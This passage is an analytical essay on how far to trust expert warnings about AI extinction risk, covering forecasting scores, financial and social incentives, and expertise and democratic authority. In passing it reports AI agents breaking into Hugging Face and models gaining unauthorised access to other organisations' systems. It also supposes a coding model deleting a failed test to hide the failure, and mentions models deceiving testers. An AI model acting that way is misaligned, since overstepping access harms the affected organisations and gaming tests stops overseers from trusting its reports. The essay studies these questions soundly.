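Ngo and Garfinkel are both right, because they are answering different questions. Yudkowsky's arguments are worth reading because he identified a problem that Nobel laureates and company leaders now take seriously. His record does not support adopting a probability of extinction close to 100 per cent, and counts somewhat against it. He has not asked anyone to do so, and Garfinkel notes that he has often warned against deferring too much.

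### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

A forecaster with a better record than Yudkowsky's might still habitually exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring cannot expose this habit, using two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, how many questions must F and G answer before F has a 95 per cent chance of having the better score?

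The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 or −1.20 respectively, and higher scores are better. If an event happens that the forecaster gave no chance, the log score is minus infinity, while the Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

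F and G differ only on the 1 per cent of questions where the true probability, p, is below 0.01. On each of these, G's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average. Averaged over all the questions, the difference is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a forecaster's score to be about 0.1 per question, so an average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This random variation shrinks to the size of that difference only after about a trillion questions. Under log scoring the difference is larger, about 0.000025 per question, and a hundred million questions are enough.

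These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Even a perfect forecaster scores poorly on events as unpredictable as a coin toss, so F could easily score worse than G just by being asked about more such events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the part of the score due to the events' unpredictability is then the same for all contestants, so it cancels out when we compare them.

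Suppose F and G both answer the same 100,000 questions. They give identical forecasts on about 99,000 of them, so they score the same on those. The remaining 1,000 or so events have true probabilities between 0 and 1 per cent, with an average of 0.5 per cent. About five of these events should happen, but G's forecasts imply ten. G will usually score better than F only if ten or more happen, which has about a 3 per cent chance.

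The exact calculation gives similar results. Under Brier scoring, the difference between F's and G's scores has a variance of about 0.01⁴/3 per question, which is tiny compared with 0.1. F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation, which takes 1.645² × 3/0.01² questions, or about 81,000. Under log scoring, the variance is about 0.01²/4 and the 3 in the formula becomes a 4, so it takes about 108,000 questions.

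| Scoring rule | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions | Shared questions with a true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | About 100 million | About 108,000 | About 1,080 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | About 81,000 | About 810 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Tournament organisers could expose G with about 1,000 questions on rare events and leave out the other 99,000. They would need even fewer questions to catch a worse exaggerator. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰).

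Their warning still applies in practice. The 2022 tournament has settled only 38 questions, far short of 1,000, and most of those were not about very rare events. A superforecaster may be excellent at distinguishing 60 per cent from 70 per cent but never have had to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent, and we could not tell from her scores whether she can. We would also learn little about AI from a thousand questions about earthquakes and bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing for a landing because of her record on elections.

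### From AI progress to extinction

Being right about AI progress is mostly evidence about one of the five parts of the argument for extinction, the part about capabilities growing far beyond today's. The imaginary person who gave this part and the two after it a 20 per cent chance each put extinction by this route at about 0.5 per cent. If the events of 2025 and 2026 persuade her to raise the part about capabilities to 80 per cent, her estimate rises to about 2 per cent (0.8³ × 0.2²). The person who gave every part 80 per cent is still at 33 per cent, so their estimates differ by a factor of 16 even though they now agree about how capable AI will become.

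The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament reacted in much the same way. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI would match humans or transform the economy by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to about 1 per cent. Anyone still relying on their original 0.38 per cent should therefore revise it upwards to correct for their error about the speed of progress, but that error accounts for only part of their disagreement with the experts.

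The speed of AI progress could affect the other parts of the argument too. If powerful AI arrives in five years rather than thirty, researchers have less time to find out whether their training methods work, and governments have less time to pass laws. A legislator has good reason to prepare for rapid progress, and to listen when the people who predicted it warn that time may be short. But their forecasts of benchmark scores give her no comparable reason to believe them about whether a superintelligent machine would turn on people, or whether anyone would survive if it did.

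Predictions about how AI systems behave would be more relevant. The tournament's settled questions about AI were about benchmarks and other measures of progress, not whether models would deceive their developers or break out of a closed environment. A researcher who in 2022 had predicted something like the Hugging Face hack, with a date and a probability, would now have a record much more relevant to the warnings, although such a hack is still far less severe than extinction.

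## Do money, careers and group loyalty distort the warnings?

Someone can have a good record of prediction and still have a reason to exaggerate. Goldman advised novices to find out what an expert stands to gain. In this debate, AI companies employ many of the people who give the warnings. A few donors pay for much of the safety research done elsewhere, and researchers inside and outside the companies are often friends.

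### The charge against the industry

Ball thinks the public has learned over many years to be awed by people who build AI. He says Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and now seems to believe it. The myth implies that AI, as the product of special genius, must be specially dangerous too. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes the term as marketing from its first use, when John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label that would appeal to the funder of their 1956 summer project. She argues that scientists who talk of thinking machines also benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

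Money, careers and group loyalty could distort the warnings without anyone lying. A reporter who wants to know whether AI could kill everyone calls the people who build it. Some of them predict abundance and others disaster, but both camps assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful, which is also what the companies want investors to believe. People who doubt that assumption, or who know about labour markets rather than neural networks, get fewer calls, so the argument between the two camps sounds like the full range of opinion.

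Critics have drawn three accusations from this. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), says that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

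Scott Alexander calls all three stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

### Do the warnings sell AI?

The warnings began long before anyone had a product to sell, which suggests they are not only advertising. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. Dario Amodei discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in a debate with a 62-page record. As Alexander points out, Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Sometimes the fear even helped to create a company. According to the magazine Arc, Shane Legg first took superintelligence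 seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, and he later co-founded DeepMind.

Some of the industry's harshest critics agree with Alexander here. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now attacks it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist. Torres attributed the rest to a belief that superintelligence will bring either utopia or destruction. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also thinks the insiders mean what they say, but adds that their sincerity is no reason to believe them.

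Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is therefore too strong. He himself mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. The industry adopted an existing fear and brought it to a far larger audience.

A long-held belief can still become useful to the person who holds it. Amodei may have been sincere in 2013 and have found since then that saying the same things attracts recruits, investors and invitations from governments. A company can also choose which of its many sincere employees' opinions to publicise.

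The 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents worked at universities, is strong evidence for Alexander's view that many people with no AI company to promote are worried. It doesn't show that they are "just as" worried as company staff, because for that Alexander would have to compare the two groups' answers to the same question. In the earlier surveys, researchers' estimates fell between 2022 and 2023, just when company leaders began to warn most loudly. This counts against a reply Ball could make, that the academics had merely absorbed the industry's story.

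The argument that a plot would be foolish is the weakest of the three. A company could promote its models without saying they might kill people, and talk of extinction attracts regulators' attention. However, Seymour observes that the warnings have not hurt business, and companies do sometimes carry out foolish plans.

Jensen Huang's behaviour is a better argument against the advertising theory. Nvidia profits when almost any AI company expands, so if fear sold AI, Huang would have reason to spread it. Instead he puts the chance of doom by 2030 at zero. LeCun, who according to Alexander runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried either. Both men could lose money if governments restricted AI, so they have an incentive to reassure people, just as Amodei may have an incentive to alarm them.

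Researchers inside the companies also face pressure to reassure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talk about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. Yet the same article accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", or warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the good people who must build the technology before the bad ones do.

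A general warning about AI can make the company that issues it look good, whereas a precise finding about a product already on sale may drive customers away. Readers therefore have more reason to trust a company's embarrassing disclosures, such as Anthropic's admission that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, than its chief executive's essays about the future.

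### Do they distract from present harms?

Lennard's accusation could be true even if every warning is sincere, because legislators have limited time and donors have limited money. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the people working on AI safety, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that efforts to stop people from building biological weapons with AI had taken energy away from more ordinary regulation. Ahmed would like the leading figures in AI safety to say publicly what society stands to lose if they are wrong. That is a fair request, because money and careers devoted to a danger that never comes are a real loss.

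But fear of extinction can also increase the demand for regulation of every kind. On the day Lennard's article appeared, another left-wing magazine, The Nation, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to measure whether laws on discrimination or surveillance stall when extinction is in the news. The answer would matter for how governments divide their time, but it would not be evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

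### Do they keep out rivals?

The theory about regulation covers two motives. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would favour rules that only a rich firm could meet, while one that wanted to avoid being sued would favour mild rules that it could police itself. Gebru accuses the industry's leaders of the second motive. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues, from a libertarian position, that fear of superintelligence is concentrating the industry.

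Critics can cite Anthropic's conduct in support of both suspicions. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the measures in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that the company is reining in its own development. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development, and that it had earlier refused to back a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company's executives of wearing "two faces", warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to prospective investors as a competitive advantage.

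A cynic would have predicted all of this, but it is also consistent with a chief executive who believes that the danger is real and that his rivals would carry on without him. Some older evidence supports the second explanation. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired an adviser named Page Hedley. Alexander cites a New Yorker report that Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition to prevent a catastrophic arms race, and that the coalition eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Anthropic did not exist yet, so Amodei could not have been protecting its lead.

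Tegmark's attack is evidence that the people warning about extinction are not engaged in a joint commercial plot. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years, chose the run-up to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public to denounce the company, even though Anthropic's staff had given the most widely quoted warnings of the autumn.

A company's financial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the remedy it proposes than to doubt that the danger exists. The cost of a law depends on its details, and companies employ lobbyists to shape them. A legislator could reasonably be much more suspicious of Anthropic's draft bill than of its researchers' fears.

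### People who gave up money

Several people have warned about AI at a financial cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. According to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Neither decision makes sense as an attempt to profit from hype, because someone trying to do that would have kept the shares.

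Resigning can also bring rewards. Kokotajlo started a non-profit organisation to warn about AI, and Coxon's posts reached more people than most politicians do. People who fear AI are likely to admire someone who leaves a company on principle, and may offer them a job. But few of those who resign are likely to find another job that pays as well, so the simplest explanation is that they believe what they say.

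But people have given up a great deal for sincere beliefs that turned out to be wrong. In 2011, some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings publicising his prediction that the world would end on 21 May. A resignation is good evidence against dishonesty, but the person resigning may still be mistaken, and a group of friends can all sincerely share the same mistake.

Resignations also give a one-sided picture. An employee who decides the danger is exaggerated has no reason to leave and nothing dramatic to announce. Evan Hubinger's case is harder to classify, because he stayed at Anthropic after saying AI might well kill everyone. He may think he can do more good inside the company, but his salary is also a reason to stay.

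### A few donors

Money can distort the warnings without anyone planning it. Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most independent organisations turn to private donors who are already worried about AI. Transformer reports that the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given groups working on "navigating transformative AI" more than $205 million since January 2024. Many of the donors have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

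Donors who worry about AI risk will naturally support people who also think the problem is important, even if they never ask anyone to exaggerate. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would be arguing that their own job should not exist, which gives sceptics one more reason to leave the field.

Money can also attract people with no prior commitment. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who took grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. The grants paid for a term without teaching, and some professors did not look into the ideas behind the money. The grants may not have changed what the professors believed, but they increased the number of respectable academics working on the donor's questions.

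Financial pressure does not always favour the most alarming view. Ahmed says that "doomers", who are certain of disaster and want to stop AI development, are not particularly well funded. Donors who pay for technical safety research have to believe that the problem is serious but that research could help solve it, and companies with safety teams have to believe much the same. A researcher who called the problem hopeless might be as inconvenient to them as one who denied that it existed. If so, money may pull opinions towards the middle rather than towards greater alarm.

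Donors have sometimes offered to pay for disagreement too. In 2022 the Future Fund estimated that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, there was a 15 per cent chance that a loss of control would end humanity or drastically curtail its future. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7 per cent, and the same for one that moved it up to 35 per cent. This was better than rewarding agreement, although critics could win only with arguments that the Future Fund's own staff found convincing.

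### Belonging

In some circles, giving a high p(doom) may be a way to show that you belong. Karpf says that practically the entire AI safety community is also part of the Rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. This is an exaggeration, because Hinton and Bengio came to the subject by other routes, but the overlap is large. Nobody seems to have tested whether safety researchers give higher numbers in front of their colleagues than in private. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That is suggestive, because someone who wrongly believes that all their friends say 30 per cent may be embarrassed to say 2 per cent.

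Scepticism can also signal group loyalty. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young lecturer who took extinction risk seriously then had good career reasons to keep quiet. Social pressure may therefore have made academics' estimates of the risk too low, just as it could make estimates in Berkeley too high.

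Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed study of these habits in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student decides on a career reducing the risks of AI, gets a job building language models and uses research from the same forums to make them safer. At each stage, the student gets evidence, friends and job prospects from the same people.

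Other sciences also train their own members, but most of them expose new work to strangers. Ahmed points out that safety researchers often publish in web forums without peer review and build on one another's posts quickly. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site, researchers have to earn the trust of existing members, and doing alignment work for a living is not enough. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

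AI safety researchers have little contact even with the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that 5 per cent of them accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it is to find an independent expert. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit organisation for alignment research, and Alexander counts him among the people who warn about AI without a company's interest behind them. Transformer uses him as an example of how closely connected the field is. METR, which tests the leading companies' models, began as a project of his organisation. When Transformer's article appeared, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation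 and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. None of this is improper, and Transformer found that people generally handled such ties in good faith, but the ties mean that the company, the tester, the government body and the donor can't be counted as four separate sources.

The habit most likely to damage the evidence is reading too much into experiments. In a paper quoted by Transformer, researchers warn that worried scientists may read "rogue" behaviour into what a model does. They compare work on scheming AI with studies from 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language, in which hopeful scientists saw more meaning in the apes' signs than was there. Such a mistake would matter because the behaviour of current models is the part of the argument that safety researchers know best. However, the British government's researchers did publish their reassuring result on sabotage.

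Ahmed's research explains how a belief can spread whether it is true or false. She did not set out to test her interviewees' predictions, and even a correct theory would need forums, jobs and donors to attract followers. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as "very earnest".

### How the field received a critical paper

In *Democratising Risk*, a paper published in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous method and for relying on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which mixes moral assumptions about humanity's long-term potential with the scientific analysis of danger. They wanted the field to be more democratic and to include a wider range of values, but they did not argue that the danger was imaginary.

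Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the effective altruism movement's forum. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published text was the 28th version. She and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers told them that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending donors. Senior scholars said privately that criticising the movement's central figures might make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write. Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

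The donors replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, apologised for what the critics had gone through and offered to fund critical work. A commenter who made funding decisions wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone. Another said whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of a separate fund said it was interested in paying for critiques.

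Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was poor. One complained that it tried to cover too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing for it. The same reader asked what people had actually done to try to prevent publication, and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw money. He or she also thought donors had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, which several others found alarming.

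Cremer is reporting her own experience and does not name the people who pressed her, but the donors' replies are compatible with her account. Scholars who expect to lose funding for criticism will keep quiet even if no donor would have punished them. A public promise not to punish critics is easy to make, and people who depend on grants may wait to see whether critics still get funded. An outsider who sees little criticism of the field's leaders should therefore not assume that few people disagree.

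The criticisms in this case were about method, values and democracy, so they don't show that the field is hiding evidence that AI is safe. Transformer published a long attack on the field's insularity, although it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which supports the field.

### How much to discount

Suppose a legislator is 10 per cent confident that the danger deserves serious attention, and a researcher would have a 90 per cent chance of warning about it if it were real and a 30 per cent chance if it were not. A single warning from that researcher would raise the legislator's confidence to 25 per cent.

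She then learns that the researcher's employer benefits from such warnings. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this interest would have led the researcher, through dishonesty or wishful thinking, to give the warning whatever the facts. The probability of hearing it is now about 93 per cent if the danger is real (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9) and 53 per cent if it is not (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.3). Because the warning is only 1.75 times as likely if the danger is real, her confidence should rise from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. If she were certain that the researcher would have given the warning regardless, her confidence should stay at 10 per cent.

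Her confidence should not fall below the 10 per cent she started with, however corrupt the researcher is, because a worthless warning is not evidence that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a door may be insecure even if the locksmith who says so wants to sell a lock.

If the researcher had instead resigned and given up the shares, financial interest would no longer explain the warning, and the legislator could go back to 25 per cent. She should not go much higher, because the original figures were already based on the assumption that the researcher was honest.

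Reassurance from people with an interest in giving it needs the same discount. By the figures above, a researcher with nothing to gain has a 10 per cent chance of reassuring her if the danger is real and a 70 per cent chance if it is not, so his reassurance should lower her confidence that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If there is a one-in-three chance that the speaker would be reassuring whatever the facts, for example because he sells AI chips, her confidence should fall only to about 5 per cent.

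## If they are right about the risk, should they decide the policy?

Suppose the legislator has applied all these discounts and still agrees with the researchers that there is a worrying chance advanced AI could kill everyone. A group of safety researchers asks her to vote for a ban on training more capable models. The owner of a small software firm accepts everything they say about the danger but asks her to vote against the ban because it would ruin him. The researchers know far more about AI than he does, but they may have no more right than he does to decide what the law should be.

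### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund made the best-known argument that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, people who want the wise to rule usually rely on three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know those answers better than others do, and their knowledge justifies giving them power over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. He asks anyone who moves from knowledge to power, "what makes you boss?", and calls that step the "expert/boss fallacy".

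Even in medicine, where patients usually do what they are told, a doctor's right to treat us comes from our consent, not from medical skill, as Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. A surgeon who knows which operation would save a patient may not perform it if the patient refuses. Citizens have never given AI researchers that kind of consent.

Power over people who have not consented to it needs some other justification, and Estlund thinks it must be one that every reasonable citizen could accept. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he considered whether economists should get extra votes. He argued that even if economists do know best, some reasonable people could doubt it, so the economists' knowledge does not justify giving them that power.

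Someone can have such doubts without questioning anyone's honesty. A well-informed group may share a bias that nobody has noticed, and the harm from that bias may outweigh the benefit of the group's knowledge. A citizen who learns that few donors fund independent safety research, and that many of the researchers are friends, could reasonably worry about this even if they can't point to a mistake.

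Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He thought that if it is arrogant to do that because you know better, it must be even more arrogant when you don't. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority gives orders just as a panel of economists would, and said his own question can sometimes have a good answer. His answer is that an election does not require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser. He also thinks we hold elections rather than toss coins because democratic decisions tend to be better than chance.

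People who reject Estlund's test can still reach much the same conclusion. Joseph Raz, whose argument Zagzebski borrowed for experts' beliefs, held that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following its orders than by judging for themselves. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's orders fail this test for people who find it as hard to identify the expert as to solve the original problem. In a society with many different outlooks, some citizens will have no reason to obey any expert, and others will have reason to obey different ones. If one voter has grounds to follow Hinton and another has grounds to follow LeCun, neither man has authority over both voters.

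In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter adds the practical objection that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no one has sufficiently robust expertise. Policy on AI extinction risk is a clear case. Researchers can show that a model deceived its testers, but they have no comparable evidence about whether China would keep to a treaty.

### The incompetent jury

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right against incompetent voters, just as defendants have a right against incompetent juries. If a jury convicts a man of murder without listening to the evidence, the verdict is unjust even if he is guilty. Voters' decisions can also deprive people of their property, freedom or lives. Brennan would replace universal suffrage with a "moderate epistocracy", in which only people with enough political competence may vote.

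In his blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan calls Brennan's answer to Estlund the highlight of the article. Brennan argues that incompetent people should not hold power over others, not that experts deserve power because they are experts. Similarly, a law against drunk driving takes drunk people off the road without putting driving instructors in charge of it. Brennan admits that some citizens could reasonably object to an epistocracy too, but he considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

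By Brennan's principle, it is wrong for a parliament to vote on AI without having read the evidence. But the principle gives safety researchers a much weaker claim to decide policy than they might hope. To judge a ban competently, they would have to understand trade, policing and diplomacy as well as neural networks. If competence means a demonstrated ability to tell which policies would prevent extinction, nobody has it, and somebody must still decide. Choosing who sets the voters' exam would also be a problem, because Hubinger and LeCun would write very different questions and either might fail the exam the other wrote.

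Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and rule by the informed, because a well-functioning representative democracy already gives better-informed people more power, in ways that escape Estlund's objections. A legislator has a staff, a library and the power to call witnesses, so she can learn much more about AI than most of the people who elected her. They don't have to agree that she is wiser, and they can vote her out.

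Extinction might seem an exception, because an electorate that made this mistake would get no second chance. Estlund (2019) himself asks how firmly we should insist on democracy when another arrangement might do better. Elected governments can partly prepare for this problem. Many let public health officials order a quarantine without waiting for a vote, and a law could let a regulator halt the training of a dangerous model within the hour. The regulator would use its expertise, but its authority would come from the law, and the legislature could revoke it.

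Most safety researchers are not asking to decide policy themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to act, and making such requests is what citizens in a democracy are supposed to do. It is harder to say what reasons a government may give for a policy when it takes the researchers' advice.

### Restricting people on the strength of a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can supply the explanation. They give the example of a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download. The ban would mainly burden the people and companies who benefit from these models. If the owner of a software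 firm asked why he had to bear that burden, telling him that an expert put the risk at 10 per cent would not give him an explanation he could examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less demanding when the stakes are lower, as with preparations for economic disruption. But they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because they think people who want restrictions must justify their estimates to a higher standard than opponents must justify low ones.

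One reader replied in a comment below the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader was talking about evidence, but the same reasoning applies to legitimacy. A government that leaves companies free to build ever more powerful systems lets them expose everyone to a danger that most people never agreed to. The belief that the risk is too small to justify a law is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it. If the legislator votes against the ban, the firm owner's neighbour can complain that her vote puts his children's lives at risk because of a forecast he can't check.

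Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that forcing people to stop something is worse than failing to protect them. Governments accept this for books, which they need very strong reasons to ban. They do the opposite for medicines, and an American drug company must show that a new product is safe and effective before selling it. An AI model resembles a book in some ways and a drug in others, and which comparison the law should follow is a political choice that machine-learning research can't settle.

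I would still hold supporters of a ban to part of Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

Unlike a bare percentage, a published account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face gives the firm owner a reason they can read, question and take to another engineer.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even a researcher who wants only to report the facts has to decide when the evidence is good enough to report. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that this decision involves values, because it depends on which mistake would be worse. One of her examples is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who calls every borderline case a cancer will rarely miss a real danger but will sometimes prompt regulators to impose unnecessary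 costs. One who calls them all harmless will miss real dangers more often.

Safety researchers also face borderline cases. Suppose a coding model deletes a test that its program has just failed. The deletion may have been an attempt to hide the failure or just a clumsy cleanup. A researcher who most fears missing a dangerous model has a reason to record the case as deception, while one who most fears a false alarm has a reason to wait for more evidence.

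The decision to restrict AI also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to restrict it when the danger is real would be 99 times as bad as restricting it needlessly, restriction is the better bet whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). If failing to act would be only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two people who agree about all the evidence and put the chance at 5 per cent would therefore vote differently if one accepted the first ratio and the other accepted the second.

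Where they can, researchers should state a probability and let politicians choose the threshold for action, but the probability itself depends on how the researchers classified borderline cases. Douglas thinks values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but may never replace evidence. For example, a researcher may demand less proof of deception because the consequences of missing it are terrible, but she can't treat her wish for a ban as evidence of it.

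Politicians have their own reasons to present choices about values as complex technical decisions. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, cite earlier interviews in which science policymakers seemed to do this. It can let them avoid responsibility for a difficult choice or hide why they made it. A law that required AI to be "safe enough" and left a technical committee to define that would have the same effect, unless the legislature also said how much risk it was willing to accept.

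### Eight billion people and a fifth of the risk

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, those risks amount to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. A policy that removed a fifth of the risk would save 48 million expected lives on the experts' estimate and about 6 million on the superforecasters'.

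Six million lives is still an enormous benefit. If a government valued each life at $1 million, far below the figure American regulators use, the policy would be worth up to about $6 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate and $48 trillion on the experts'. A policy that cost $1 trillion would be worth its cost on either estimate. The disagreement over the probability would change the decision only for policies that cost between $6 trillion and $48 trillion.

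This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the policy works. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly commented that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, and they can't learn that from a p(doom). The table shows expected lives saved under different assumptions about the policy.

| Effect of the policy on the risk | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 0.38% |
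|---|---|---|
| Removes half of it | 120 million | 15 million |
| Removes a fifth | 48 million | 6 million |
| Removes a hundredth | 2.4 million | 0.3 million |
| Increases it by a fifth | −48 million | −6 million |

A superforecaster who thinks the policy would halve the risk expects it to save more lives than does an expert who thinks it would remove a hundredth of the risk. The bottom row matters because Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Someone might think so because a ban in one country would leave AI development to less careful developers in another. If they are right, the policy does the most damage when the danger is greatest, so a high p(doom) doesn't justify it.

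Suppose the policy also delays, by six years, medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. The resulting 6 million deaths would cancel the policy's whole benefit on the superforecasters' estimate, but only an eighth of it on the experts'. The people who die waiting for a treatment are also different from the people the policy protects. Safety researchers have no special insight into whether it is fair to ask sick people to accept the delay.

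Many people would object to using such numbers in law at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Some people who worry about extinction also count the people who would never be born. If there could be a quadrillion of them, a policy that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save a million expected lives, and almost any sacrifice would seem justified. Whether unborn people should count in this way is a moral question, and much of the public may disagree with the researchers about it. Nathan and Hyams cite a study suggesting that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some survive.

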